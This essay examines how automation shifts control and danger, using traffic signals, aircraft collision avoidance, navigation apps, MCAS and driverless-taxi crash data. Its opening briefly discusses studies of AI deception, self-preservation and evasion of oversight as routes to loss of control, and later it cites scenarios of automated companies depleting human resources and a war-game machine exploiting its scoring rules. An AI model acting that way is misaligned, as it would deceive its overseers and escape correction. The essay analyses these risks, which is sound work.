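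A third reply, from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), is that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep effective rights to decide, other ways to do the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Each step from delegation to a permanent loss of influence needs its own evidence. The Minnesota legislature kept all three safeguards for its ramp meters and used them. This doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, who describe conditions that do not yet exist, but it means the later steps of their argument need more support than the earlier ones.

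The scenario is an example of passive loss of control, a term that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) takes from the International AI Safety Report. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions because they trust AI systems or face competition, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, for example by deceiving the people who supervise them.

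Active and passive loss of control require different evidence. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to active loss, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged it "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limits, not that it is unlikely. Most of the limits came from artificial test settings, and the studies covered only systems available up to mid-2025. The assessment left out passive loss, about which tests of a model's behavior would reveal little. Passive loss depends more on whether people can still do the task, what would be lost by stopping, and who would gain from refusing to stop.

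Hidden mistakes and lost skills can also make each other worse. A system that hid its mistakes would be more dangerous in a workplace where nobody could do the job by hand anymore, because nobody could recognize the mistakes.

Neither kind of loss has to be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will lose it for good. Passengers asleep on an overnight flight have almost no influence over anything, but they will get it back in the morning. People might also have considerable influence over a system while losing the means to keep it.

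A calculation shows how the two can come apart. Suppose people have lost most of their influence over some system and have a 40% chance of regaining it in each decade. The chance that they still haven't regained it after five decades is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 8%, and it continues to fall toward zero. Now suppose that the chance starts at 40% but halves every decade, because skills fade and more activities come to rely on the system. Then

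**chance of never regaining influence = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × … ≈ 39%**

People have equally little influence in the first decade in both cases, so measuring their influence then would not show which case they were in. To find out, someone would have to measure whether control was becoming harder to take back, perhaps by occasionally turning the system off, as Minnesota did.

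## Whether automated traffic management concentrates control

The Minnesota legislature could turn off every ramp meter for a test with one decision because a single department ran them all. If each ramp had belonged to a different town, the test would have needed dozens of agreements. But central control also let one department's settings affect commuters across the region. Adaptive traffic signals raise the same problem, since a program in one building can time most of the lights in a city.

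### How adaptive signals work

Coordinating a network of traffic signals involves setting three timings. The cycle is the time a junction takes to run through all its greens once. The split is each competing road's share of the cycle. The offset is when a junction's green begins relative to its neighbors' greens. If two junctions are 300 meters apart and cars travel at 10 meters per second, the second light should turn green about 30 seconds after the first, so that cars leaving the first don't have to stop at the second.

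The UK Department for Transport's *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), a leaflet for traffic authorities, reports that fixed signal plans go out of date by about 3% a year, and that updating Toronto's would have taken 30 person-years. In early attempts to automate this work, computers chose a new plan from a library, or calculated one, whenever traffic changed. The frequent switching disrupted traffic, and the results were worse than changing plans at set times of day.

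SCOOT, which a British government laboratory began developing in 1973, makes many small changes instead. Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981), in *SCOOT*, explain that detectors, usually wire loops under the road, sit at the upstream end of each street and register cars well before they reach the light. A central computer records how the flow varies over each cycle, allows for the drive to the stop line, and predicts the queue there. Together these predictions make up a shared model of the network. The program tries small changes in the model and carries out the ones that help:

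- **Split:** A few seconds before each change of lights, it compares changing on time with changing up to four seconds earlier or later.
- **Offset:** Once per cycle, it considers moving all of a junction's timings four seconds earlier or later.
- **Cycle:** Every few minutes, it lengthens or shortens the cycle for a whole group of junctions, aiming to keep the busiest one at about 90% of its capacity.

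In a network of 50 junctions, each with three stages in a 90-second cycle, setting the split alone requires 6,000 decisions an hour (50 × 3 × 40). About two-thirds of these decisions leave the split unchanged. Because each adjustment is so small, a few bad decisions caused by a faulty detector do little harm.

In trials in Glasgow and Coventry, Hunt and colleagues found about 12% less delay with SCOOT than with up-to-date fixed plans. The advantage was larger when traffic was unusual. After a baseball game in Toronto, SCOOT cut delays by 61%.

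SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, came from the roads department of New South Wales in the 1970s. McCann, in *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin*, describes its use at more than 750 junctions in and around Dublin. Its detectors are at the stop line, where they measure the gaps between cars to find out how much of the green was wasted:

**degree of saturation = [green time − (total gap time − number of cars × ideal gap)] ÷ green time**

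Suppose 15 cars cross during a 30-second green, with gaps that add up to 21 seconds. If the ideal gap is one second, the cars needed only 15 seconds of gaps, so six seconds of green went unused. The degree of saturation is (30 − 6) ÷ 30, or 80%. SCATS calculates the ideal gap for each lane from the heaviest flow it has recorded there, so nobody has to enter it.

### Which decisions leave the junction

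SCATS leaves some decisions to the controller in each junction's roadside cabinet, which skips a phase when nobody is waiting for it, ends a green early when traffic is light, and enforces the time pedestrians need to cross. In the usual mode, the controller needs a go-ahead signal from the regional computer before ending a phase. Each regional computer can handle up to 250 junctions and sets their cycle, split and offset. If communications fail, each junction in Dublin falls back on its own timings or a stored plan.

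AITPM's *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills*, an article for Australian traffic professionals, says that SCATS is "not the big brother system". That seems a fair description of how it works from second to second. But Lowrie's *Sydney Co-Ordinated Adaptive Traffic System SCATS* says its purpose is to control traffic by area instead of one junction at a time. A junction can't set its own cycle length if it has to stay in step with its neighbors.

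City staff still decide what the program should count as good traffic. SCOOT scores possible changes using a performance index, which in its basic form is the sum of the queues. Suppose that moving one junction's greens four seconds earlier would shorten the main road's queue from 8 cars to 6 and lengthen a side street's from 3 to 4. The total would fall from 11 to 10, so the program would make the change. But suppose the city has given the side street a weight of 3 because it carries buses. The weighted total would rise from 17 to 18, so the program would leave the timings alone.

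Dublin's settings favor main roads. SCATS uses "votes" for the timings that would suit each approach to a junction, but in Dublin only votes from main-road approaches can lengthen the cycle. In one of McCann's examples, a side road is at 74% saturation and the main road at 71%. Both figures count toward the split of green time, but only the main road's counts toward the cycle length. Once the cycle passes a set length, such as 100 seconds, every extra second goes to the main road.

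SCOOT also lets a city hold traffic back on chosen streets to protect a sensitive area, a practice the Department for Transport calls gating. Gating kept the one-way system in Kingston town center from locking up by moving the queues elsewhere, and drivers in those queues may not know that anyone chose to put them there.

The office has a lot of central control, but most of it did not come from automation. It already timed every light in the city under fixed plans, and the lights could not respond to anyone. The adaptive program replaced those plans in regulating the lights, while the office continued to set the goals.

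Adaptive signals did make cities dependent on a common design. More than 170 towns and cities used SCOOT at the time of the 1999 leaflet, which describes the core software as "standard to all installations". More than 350 now use it, according to *SCOOT*, a page by its developer, TRL Software. SCATS runs the signals throughout the Australian state of Victoria, where it controlled more than 4,000 sets in 2018, according to Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation*. Each city can choose its own weights, but a change to the core software could affect every city that uses it.

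### Collision avoidance between aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, has no central computer. Each aircraft's unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and works out their distance and height from the replies. If another aircraft gets close, the unit first warns the crew to look for it. If a collision still seems possible, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken order such as "climb" or "descend". The pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and fly the maneuver themselves.

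Two aircraft must not both climb or both descend, so their units coordinate. The first unit to select "climb" sends the other a message that restricts it to "descend", and repeats the message every second. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher identification number switches. The procedure works between any two equipped aircraft, without a person or ground station deciding which one climbs.

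On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were both at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The German investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) describes a Swiss controller working alone at two screens. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode, without the visual alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the planes collided. The main telephone system was also off for much of the time, and he was busy with a late arrival at another airport.

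| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but another call overlaps and the controller misses it |
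| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was indicating a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

Either the controller's instruction or TCAS alone would probably have prevented the collision. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have been enough if TCAS had not reacted. The Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had followed TCAS instead, climbing at the usual 1,500 feet per minute after a five-second delay, it would have been nearly 1,900 feet above the Boeing.

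The rules gave the Tupolev's crew little help. Its operations manual gave air traffic control priority in avoiding collisions. International guidance told pilots to use their best judgment, and the manufacturer described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The BFU argued that following the advisory is the only response the system allows, because the pilot has no better basis for a decision. A pilot who acts independently also defeats the other aircraft's maneuver, which depends on both crews complying.

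US rules now explicitly require pilots to follow the advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the flight or they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not give instructions that contradict it. According to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a pilot's website, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has come to agree with the US practice.

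For perhaps half a minute, a device's instructions take precedence over the human controller's. This doesn't give the device control of air traffic as a whole, because its authority covers only one vertical maneuver, the pilots carry it out, and control returns to the ground once the conflict is over.

Control over the collision avoidance system's design is much more concentrated than control over its operation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes a common decision logic that the US research organization MITRE developed, a version of which is mandated worldwide. Europeans had noticed a weakness in how the logic reversed an order when one aircraft did not comply, which led to a proposed change in 2004. The encounter at Überlingen never met the conditions for a reversal. One condition was that the aircraft already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, which is hard to satisfy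 when both are descending together.

A weakness in that logic could affect any encounter between aircraft that used it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* tested a revised version on more than eight million simulated encounters derived from real flights. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* allows a newer system, ACAS X, as an alternative that works with the existing one. That should make the decision logic less uniform, although any two systems must still share coordination rules.

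### Navigation apps

Navigation apps only suggest routes, and drivers can ignore them, but very many people use these apps. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) puts Google Maps alone at more than two billion monthly users.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They used real route suggestions from several services and varied the share of drivers who followed them from 0% to 100%. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random error to represent imperfect knowledge.

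At low adoption, drivers spread over slightly more roads than before. At full adoption in heavy traffic, the number of road segments in use fell by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome. Traffic moved to highways and major roads, which make up about 6% of the network. In Florence, these roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% to 36%.

In heavy traffic in Milan, some services cut total emissions by about 20% at full adoption. But in Rome, where the apps sent cars to roads that were already busy, one service raised them by as much as 9% at high adoption. The simulation used typical traffic conditions rather than live reports, so real apps might do more to steer drivers around jams. Even so, it shows how advice that makes sense for each driver can put too many cars on the same road.

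By the working definition, this is influence, not control. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that the services optimize each driver's trip separately, partly because they cannot enforce or predict drivers' compliance. Such an app has a target for each trip but none for the amount of traffic on a street, so it does not treat a thousand extra cars there as an error to correct.

An app company could come to control traffic without gaining any power to command drivers. Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour choose between two streets, 600 of them use the app, and 90% of those follow its suggestions. The app can then steer 540 drivers. If the other 460 divide evenly, the company could set the traffic on the first street anywhere from 230 to 770 cars an hour. If it chose a target of 400, measured the flow and adjusted its suggestions, it would be controlling the street's traffic. Every driver could still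 refuse, but enough would comply to keep the flow near the target. A company that tried to hold the flow at 100 would fail because it would lack the requisite variety to bring the flow below 230.

### Measuring concentration

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by adding the squares of the companies' market shares. The same sum can describe how many outcomes depend on the same controller:

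**concentration = (first controller's share)² + (second controller's share)² + …**

If each of a city's 100 junctions has its own controller, each controller's share of the junctions is 0.01, and the sum of the squared shares is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. If one central program times all the junctions, its share is 1 and the sum is also 1. This sum is the chance that two junctions picked at random (possibly the same one twice) have the same controller.

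If each of the 100 junctions has its own controller but all the controllers run identical software, concentration measured by operation is 0.01, because each controller senses its own traffic and makes its own decisions. Measured by design, it is 1, because the same code makes every decision. An error in that code can affect all 100 junctions, whereas a broken controller affects only one.

Concentration can also be measured by software design. If 70 junctions use one company's software and 30 use another's, it is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A third figure measures concentration in goal-setting. If ten districts each chose the weights for ten junctions, it would be 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, even if one computer carried out all their choices.

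The three figures can move in different directions. When a city replaces fixed plans with SCOOT, goal-setting within the city stays at 1 because the same office remains responsible. Across 350 equally sized towns using the same core software, goal-setting would be about 0.003 and design would be 1. TCAS is similar in that its operation is spread over thousands of aircraft while most of its design is in one logic.

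The measure treats a quiet crossroads and the busiest junction in the city as equally important unless one weights them. It can also miss that different designs behave alike. Cornacchia and colleagues found that the routes from competing navigation services overlapped by 76% on average, and that traffic concentrated in much the same way when drivers used a mix of services. Counting companies would therefore make route choice look more varied than it is.

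### Three recent failures

On August 28, 2023, Britain's air traffic service lost its automatic processing of flight plans. A plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris included two waypoints with the same code, one in North Dakota and one in Normandy. The software confused them, could not work out a valid route across British airspace, and shut down to avoid passing on data that might be wrong. The backup then processed the same plan and shut down too. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with several hundred automatically. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

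Measured by operation, concentration was 1, since the whole country relied on one system at a time. The second machine ran the same software, so it protected against a broken computer but not against a flight plan that the software couldn't handle. The country lost the capacity to handle its normal traffic, but controllers still had radar and radios, and they kept aircraft safely apart by letting fewer of them fly.

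On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic signals, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Each car drives itself, so concentration by operation was very low. But they all used the same driving software, which is designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes sends a remote worker a request for confirmation. Waymo said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a spike in these requests had created a backlog.

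Such a backlog can form suddenly. Suppose ten workers can each answer one request a minute. They keep up with nine requests a minute, but at 15 the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the newest faces a delay of 15 minutes. Requesting help is reasonable when one car needs it, but it works badly when hundreds need it at once for the same reason. The signals had a similar weakness, because their controllers, however independent, relied on the same electricity supply.

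In the Airbus case, a single event revealed the common design. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, injuring at least 15 people. Airbus traced the problem to a flight-control computer and found that intense solar radiation could corrupt its data. On November 28 it called for immediate changes to about 6,000 aircraft of the A320 family. For most, airlines only had to restore an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours, and they had fixed nearly all the aircraft within days.

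Each of those aircraft had its own computers and its own pilots, so a measure of operation alone would have shown almost no concentration. The shared design put a known weakness in thousands of aircraft, but it also allowed one remedy to reach them quickly. Had there been 50 different designs, fewer aircraft would have had this fault, but engineers would have had 50 designs to check. (Whether this makes flying more or less dangerous is a separate matter.)

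| System | By operation | By design | What else the units shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| British flight plans | 1 | 1 | A backup with the same software |
| Waymo's fleet | Close to 0 | 1 | Remote workers and a dependence on working signals |
| The recalled A320s | Close to 0 | Close to 1 | A manufacturer that could order a remedy |

### Where the control goes

If a junction loses control over its timings, that control may have passed to the people who chose the automated system's goals rather than to the system itself. SCOOT does regulate queues, and TCAS does choose between climbing and descending, but neither chose what to aim for.

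Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, makes this argument about AI agents in companies. A human subordinate may resist an order or try to gain influence, so formal authority never guarantees obedience. Shariff argues that an AI agent has no such tendency, and that a system with no ambition is "a perfect instrument" for whoever controls its objective, the actions it may take, and the data it uses to determine its authority.

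Dublin's signals fit this well. A police officer directing traffic might take pity on a side street that had waited too long, but the program will apply the main-road rule every time until someone changes the setting. Whoever does so alters thousands of decisions a day without having to persuade anyone at the junctions. Shariff recommends that someone other than the technology department audit this kind of authority. That seems sensible for signals too, because a driver at a red light can't see the weights.

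Automated systems do not perfectly carry out the wishes of the people who configure them. The British flight-plan software had no ambition, yet it did something that nobody who configured it wanted. Such a system carries out its instructions as written, even when its designers would have changed them if they had foreseen the case. Control over the configuration is also divided among the company that writes the core software, the supplier that connects it to the street and the city that sets the weights. Each determines part of the result, and it is possible that none of them understands all of it.

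It is also possible that nobody gained control. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption alone can make people lose control, without an AI system gaining any. The British failure is an example involving ordinary software. Passengers lost control over where they would spend the night, and airlines lost control over their schedules. Neither the software nor its owner, which was trying to get it working again, gained that control. Some passengers could still reach their destinations by train, which fits Chin and colleagues' point that people can lose control at one level without losing it at a higher one.

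Überlingen shows that adding a controller can reduce control. The human controller's instruction alone would have separated the aircraft, and so would TCAS alone, but together they led both aircraft to descend. According to tsvibt, control can't simply be added up because an agent's target determines the direction of its effect and its decision-making determines the size, so one can't substitute for the other. A city with excellent weights and broken detectors does not have half the control of a city with equally good weights and working detectors. For the same reason, the shares in the concentration measure describe what depends on what, not portions of a fixed total.

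Control can also increase without anyone losing it. If SCOOT reduces delay by 12%, the city gets closer to its goal, and most drivers get closer to theirs. The drivers in Kingston's relocated queues are an exception, so a gain for the city as a whole can hide losses for some people.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes outcomes that persist although no agent steers toward them. In one of his scenarios, automated companies trade with one another and gradually use up resources that people need to live. Stopping one company would not help much, because competitors would take its place. The outcome results more from the structure of the competition than from what any one participant wants.

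This suggests testing whether the outcome remains when the participants are replaced. With navigation apps, it largely does. In the simulations, routes converged under every service and under a mix of services. Even a service designed to save fuel produced much the same pattern of emissions as the others. A road can therefore become crowded without any driver or company wanting it to.

The signals fail the test because the waits in Dublin would change if the city let side roads vote on the cycle, so someone does control how the network divides its time. The three failures are mixed cases. Different flight-plan software might have accepted the Paris flight, and a different rule at dark signals would have produced fewer requests, so both outcomes depended on particular designs. But each design also reflected ordinary pressures that another organization would have faced, such as the cost of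 building a second, independent system.

A city may have both kinds of system. Suppose an app sends more drivers to a main road, and the signals respond to the longer queue by giving that road more green time. Traffic there speeds up, so the app sends more drivers. Each system works as designed, but nobody has chosen how much traffic the road should carry. If the city chose a limit and enforced it with gating, the amount of traffic on the road would have a controller.

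## How control differs from danger

Giving a city control of the traffic on a road would not by itself make the road safer. The city might use that control to keep trucks away from a school or to send them past it. Danger is the likelihood and severity of harm, whoever or whatever is in control, so knowing who controls the traffic is not enough to determine how dangerous it is.

Safety engineers use a similar definition. A US military standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), defines risk as a combination of how severe a mishap would be and how probable it is. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

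**expected harm = probability of harm × severity of harm**

A loose stair with a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $10,000 injury has an expected cost of $100 a year. So does a boiler with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 million in damage. The military standard rates risk on a grid of severity and probability instead of multiplying the two, partly because people often can't put a number on the probability. On that grid, a mishap that could kill someone is at least a medium risk unless engineers have removed the hazard.

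The Department of Defense rates a program's control separately from the severity of the harm it could cause, and uses both ratings to decide how much checking the program needs. A program that acts with nobody able to step in, but could do only negligible harm, needs safety testing. A program that only gives an operator information, but could contribute to a fatal mishap, needs safety testing and an analysis of its requirements and architecture. A program with less control can therefore need more checking. At most levels of severity, though, more control means more checking, since there are fewer chances for someone else to catch a mistake.

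### Four cases

Control and danger can occur together, separately or not at all:

| Example | Does it control anything? | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-collision avoidance on an F-16 | Yes, the flight path for a few seconds | Lower than without it |
| MCAS, as first installed on the Boeing 737 MAX | Yes, the angle of the stabilizer | Higher than without it |
| Ammonium nitrate in a warehouse | No | High |
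| A disconnected thermostat in a drawer | No | Almost none |

About three-quarters of deaths in F-16 fighters happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory and Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS, a system that takes control to prevent these crashes. According to the same page, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to check the aircraft's projected path, and starts a recovery at the last instant.

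A rough calculation shows why the system pulls up by itself instead of just warning the pilot. Suppose an F-16 is diving at an angle of 30 degrees and a speed of 250 meters per second, and the pull-up bends its path upward at 40 meters per second squared. The path is then an arc of a circle, and

**height lost = speed² × (1 − cosine of the dive angle) ÷ acceleration = 250² × 0.134 ÷ 40 ≈ 210 meters**

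The system can wait until the aircraft is a little more than 210 meters above the ground. A pilot who takes two seconds to react to a warning loses another 250 meters first, so the warning would have to sound at about 460 meters. Fighter pilots often have good reasons to be that low, and they might start to ignore a warning that sounded so often. An unconscious pilot would not react at all. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes such a case, the system's fourth confirmed save.

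AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious. The U.S. Air Force also reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure. If the system failed once in every 500 pull-ups, the chance of such a record would be less than 4%. Pilots also lose control only briefly. Defence Blog reports that they can override the system, and Asia Times reports that it returns control to them at a safe altitude.

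The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, also moved an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the plane's large engines, mounted farther forward than on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. If a sensor showed too high an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

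On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that the flight-control software MCAS relied on a single sensor and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

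In March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. The pilots cut the power to the stabilizer's motor but could not move the stabilizer by hand at that speed, and they later turned the power back on. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but said the findings should also have included the crew's handling of the emergency.

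MCAS moved the stabilizer exactly as its rule required while the pilots lost control of the aircraft. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize a malfunction and follow an existing procedure, although the manuals did not describe MCAS. In its standard for military equipment, the Department of Defense ranks training and procedures as the least effective kind of protection and advises against relying on them alone when a mishap could kill. In 2020 the FAA required a redesign in which MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and never moves the stabilizer so far that pilots can't overcome it with the control column. The redesigned system still takes control of the stabilizer, but a false reading is much less likely to cause a crash.

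About 2,750 tons of ammonium nitrate, a chemical used in fertilizer and explosives, lay in a warehouse at the port of Beirut for almost six years. It sensed nothing and had no target. In August 2020 a fire set it off, and the explosion killed more than 200 people. For most of those six years the chemical affected no one, but it was dangerous the whole time because a fire was always possible and the harm would be enormous.

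### Why a lack of intentions does not make a machine safe

Something with no intentions can still be dangerous, as ammonium nitrate is. This may be harder to see with machines, because stories about dangerous machines usually give them a motive. Wiener thought that machines could be "both effective and dangerous" without one. He compared them to the magic in "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200, his son dies in a factory accident, and the company sends the man £200 in compensation. The paw can cause this harm without malice, just by granting the wish as stated.

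Wiener's more serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from a war game with rules for scoring a victory. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by the rules at the cost of the country's survival.

Intentions make some dangers worse, because someone who intends harm looks for weak points. Suppose a building has 100 doors, each with a 1% chance of being unlocked. A gust of wind that pushes against one door at random has a 1% chance of opening it. A burglar who tries them all has a 63% chance of getting in (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

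A machine can search for weak points without wanting anything. A program that tries thousands of strategies in Wiener's war game and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to find flaws in the scoring rules, just as a burglar finds an unlocked door. A machine without a will cannot act from malice, but it can still produce false readings or malfunction.

### Why being in control does not make a machine dangerous

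The opposite inference, that a machine in control must be dangerous, needs two further premises: that the thing it controls can do serious harm, and that the machine is likely to do worse than whoever would otherwise be in control. A living-room thermostat usually meets neither condition. Auto GCAS meets the first, because a fighter jet can kill people, but not the second, because it takes over when the pilot is about to crash.

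People may find the inference from control to danger plausible because they install automatic controllers where something could go badly wrong, as in nuclear reactors and airliners. So controllers and danger often appear together, even where the controllers reduce the danger, much as doctors and sick people do.

More human control can also increase danger. *A new control problem* (Nyholm, 2022) discusses computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order. If a passenger on a highway tells it to stop, it stops in its lane and causes a major crash. A car that waited until it could pull over would give the passenger less control but be safer for everyone.

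### When losing control is the danger

Control and danger are different properties, but they are connected. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a control problem. On this view, a system stays safe only while people and machines enforce constraints on it, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when that enforcement is inadequate, which can occur even if no part has broken.

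One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Its software was supposed to shut off the engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. Investigators concluded that the jolt of the legs unfolding, high above the surface, had probably produced a false landing signal. The software would have stored that signal and shut off the engines about 40 meters up. The sensors responded to a real jolt, and the software met its written requirements. The mistake was in the requirements, which should have had the software ignore signals from before the landing.

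Leveson lists four ways a controller's action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to give a command that the situation requires, or may give a harmful one, as MCAS did. It may also give the right command too early or too late, or apply it for too long or not long enough. A pilot can make any of these mistakes too. On Air France 447, the engines and control surfaces worked throughout, but the aircraft was in danger because nobody kept the wing's angle of attack within safe limits.

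A critic could object that any accident can be described afterward as a failure of control, which would make the theory true by definition and unable to predict anything. If a meteorite hits a house, for example, one could say that nobody had enforced the constraint against meteorites. The theory is more useful for finding problems in advance, because engineers can list the constraints a system needs and check who enforces each one. That method could have identified the missing requirement in the lander's software, which a search for parts likely to break would probably have missed.

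Leveson's theory is also consistent with the four cases. The ammonium nitrate in Beirut controlled nothing, but people needed to control its surroundings by keeping fire away, and they failed. The everyday phrases "in control" and "under control" are easy to confuse, but a machine can be in control of other things without being under control itself. Danger depends heavily on whether someone keeps the hazard under control, and much less on whether the hazard controls anything.

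### How control spreads an error

A controller's mistakes affect everything it controls. Compare two fleets of 1,000 driverless vehicles. In the first, each vehicle has an independent 0.001 chance of crashing in a given year. In the second, the vehicles share a common fault, which has a 0.001 chance of making all 1,000 crash in that year and otherwise does nothing. The expected number of crashes is the same:

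**first fleet: 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 crash a year**

**second fleet: 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 crash a year**

| | Independent faults | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crashes a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no crashes in a year | About 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more crashes in a year | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of 1,000 crashes in a year | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

Two fleets with the same expected number of crashes can cause different amounts of harm. Suppose each crash seriously injures one person, and the city's hospitals can treat 50 such patients at once. Suppose also that 10% of treated patients die, compared with 50% of untreated ones. The first fleet can then expect about 0.1 deaths a year. If all 1,000 crashes in the second fleet happen together, 5 of the 50 treated patients and 475 of the 950 untreated patients die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001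 × 480, or 0.48 a year, nearly five times as many as for the first fleet.

The common fault is also harder to detect from the safety record. After five years, the first fleet will probably have had about five crashes, while the second has a 99.5% chance of having had none. Someone who judged the fleets by their records would probably choose the second. To find the fault, engineers would have to examine the design or test it under unusual conditions.

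Real fleets have both kinds of fault. A company can limit some common faults by installing new software on 50 vehicles first and waiting a month. This works if the fault appears within the month, but not if it depends on a rare event, as the Airbus fault depended on intense solar radiation.

### What the driverless-taxi data show

Driverless taxis provide a large test of whether machine control makes driving more dangerous. Waymo reports that its cars had traveled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death. That is about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020, and about 3 serious ones instead of 58.

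Waymo counts every crash that meets its criteria, whoever was at fault. For the human rate, it uses police reports and mileage from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the difference would be about 74% instead of 82%. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles.

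Waymo has a stake in the result, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, dealt with unreported crashes differently. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles, they counted 159 as reportable or possibly reportable. Only Waymo had published its mileage, so they could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

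| | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a human driver | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough to report to the police |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers' rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

Waymo's advantage in the outside study varied by city. Its rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was very small.

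The types of crash are consistent with better control of the car. Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A car has much more control over its distance from the vehicle ahead than over the driver behind. The 40% figure is less certain, because its confidence interval includes zero.

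Both studies cover only surface streets in a few cities, with almost no snow, and compare Waymo's cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard. The outside study also depends on the researchers' judgment about which crashes people would report. Neither study's results apply to other companies' cars.

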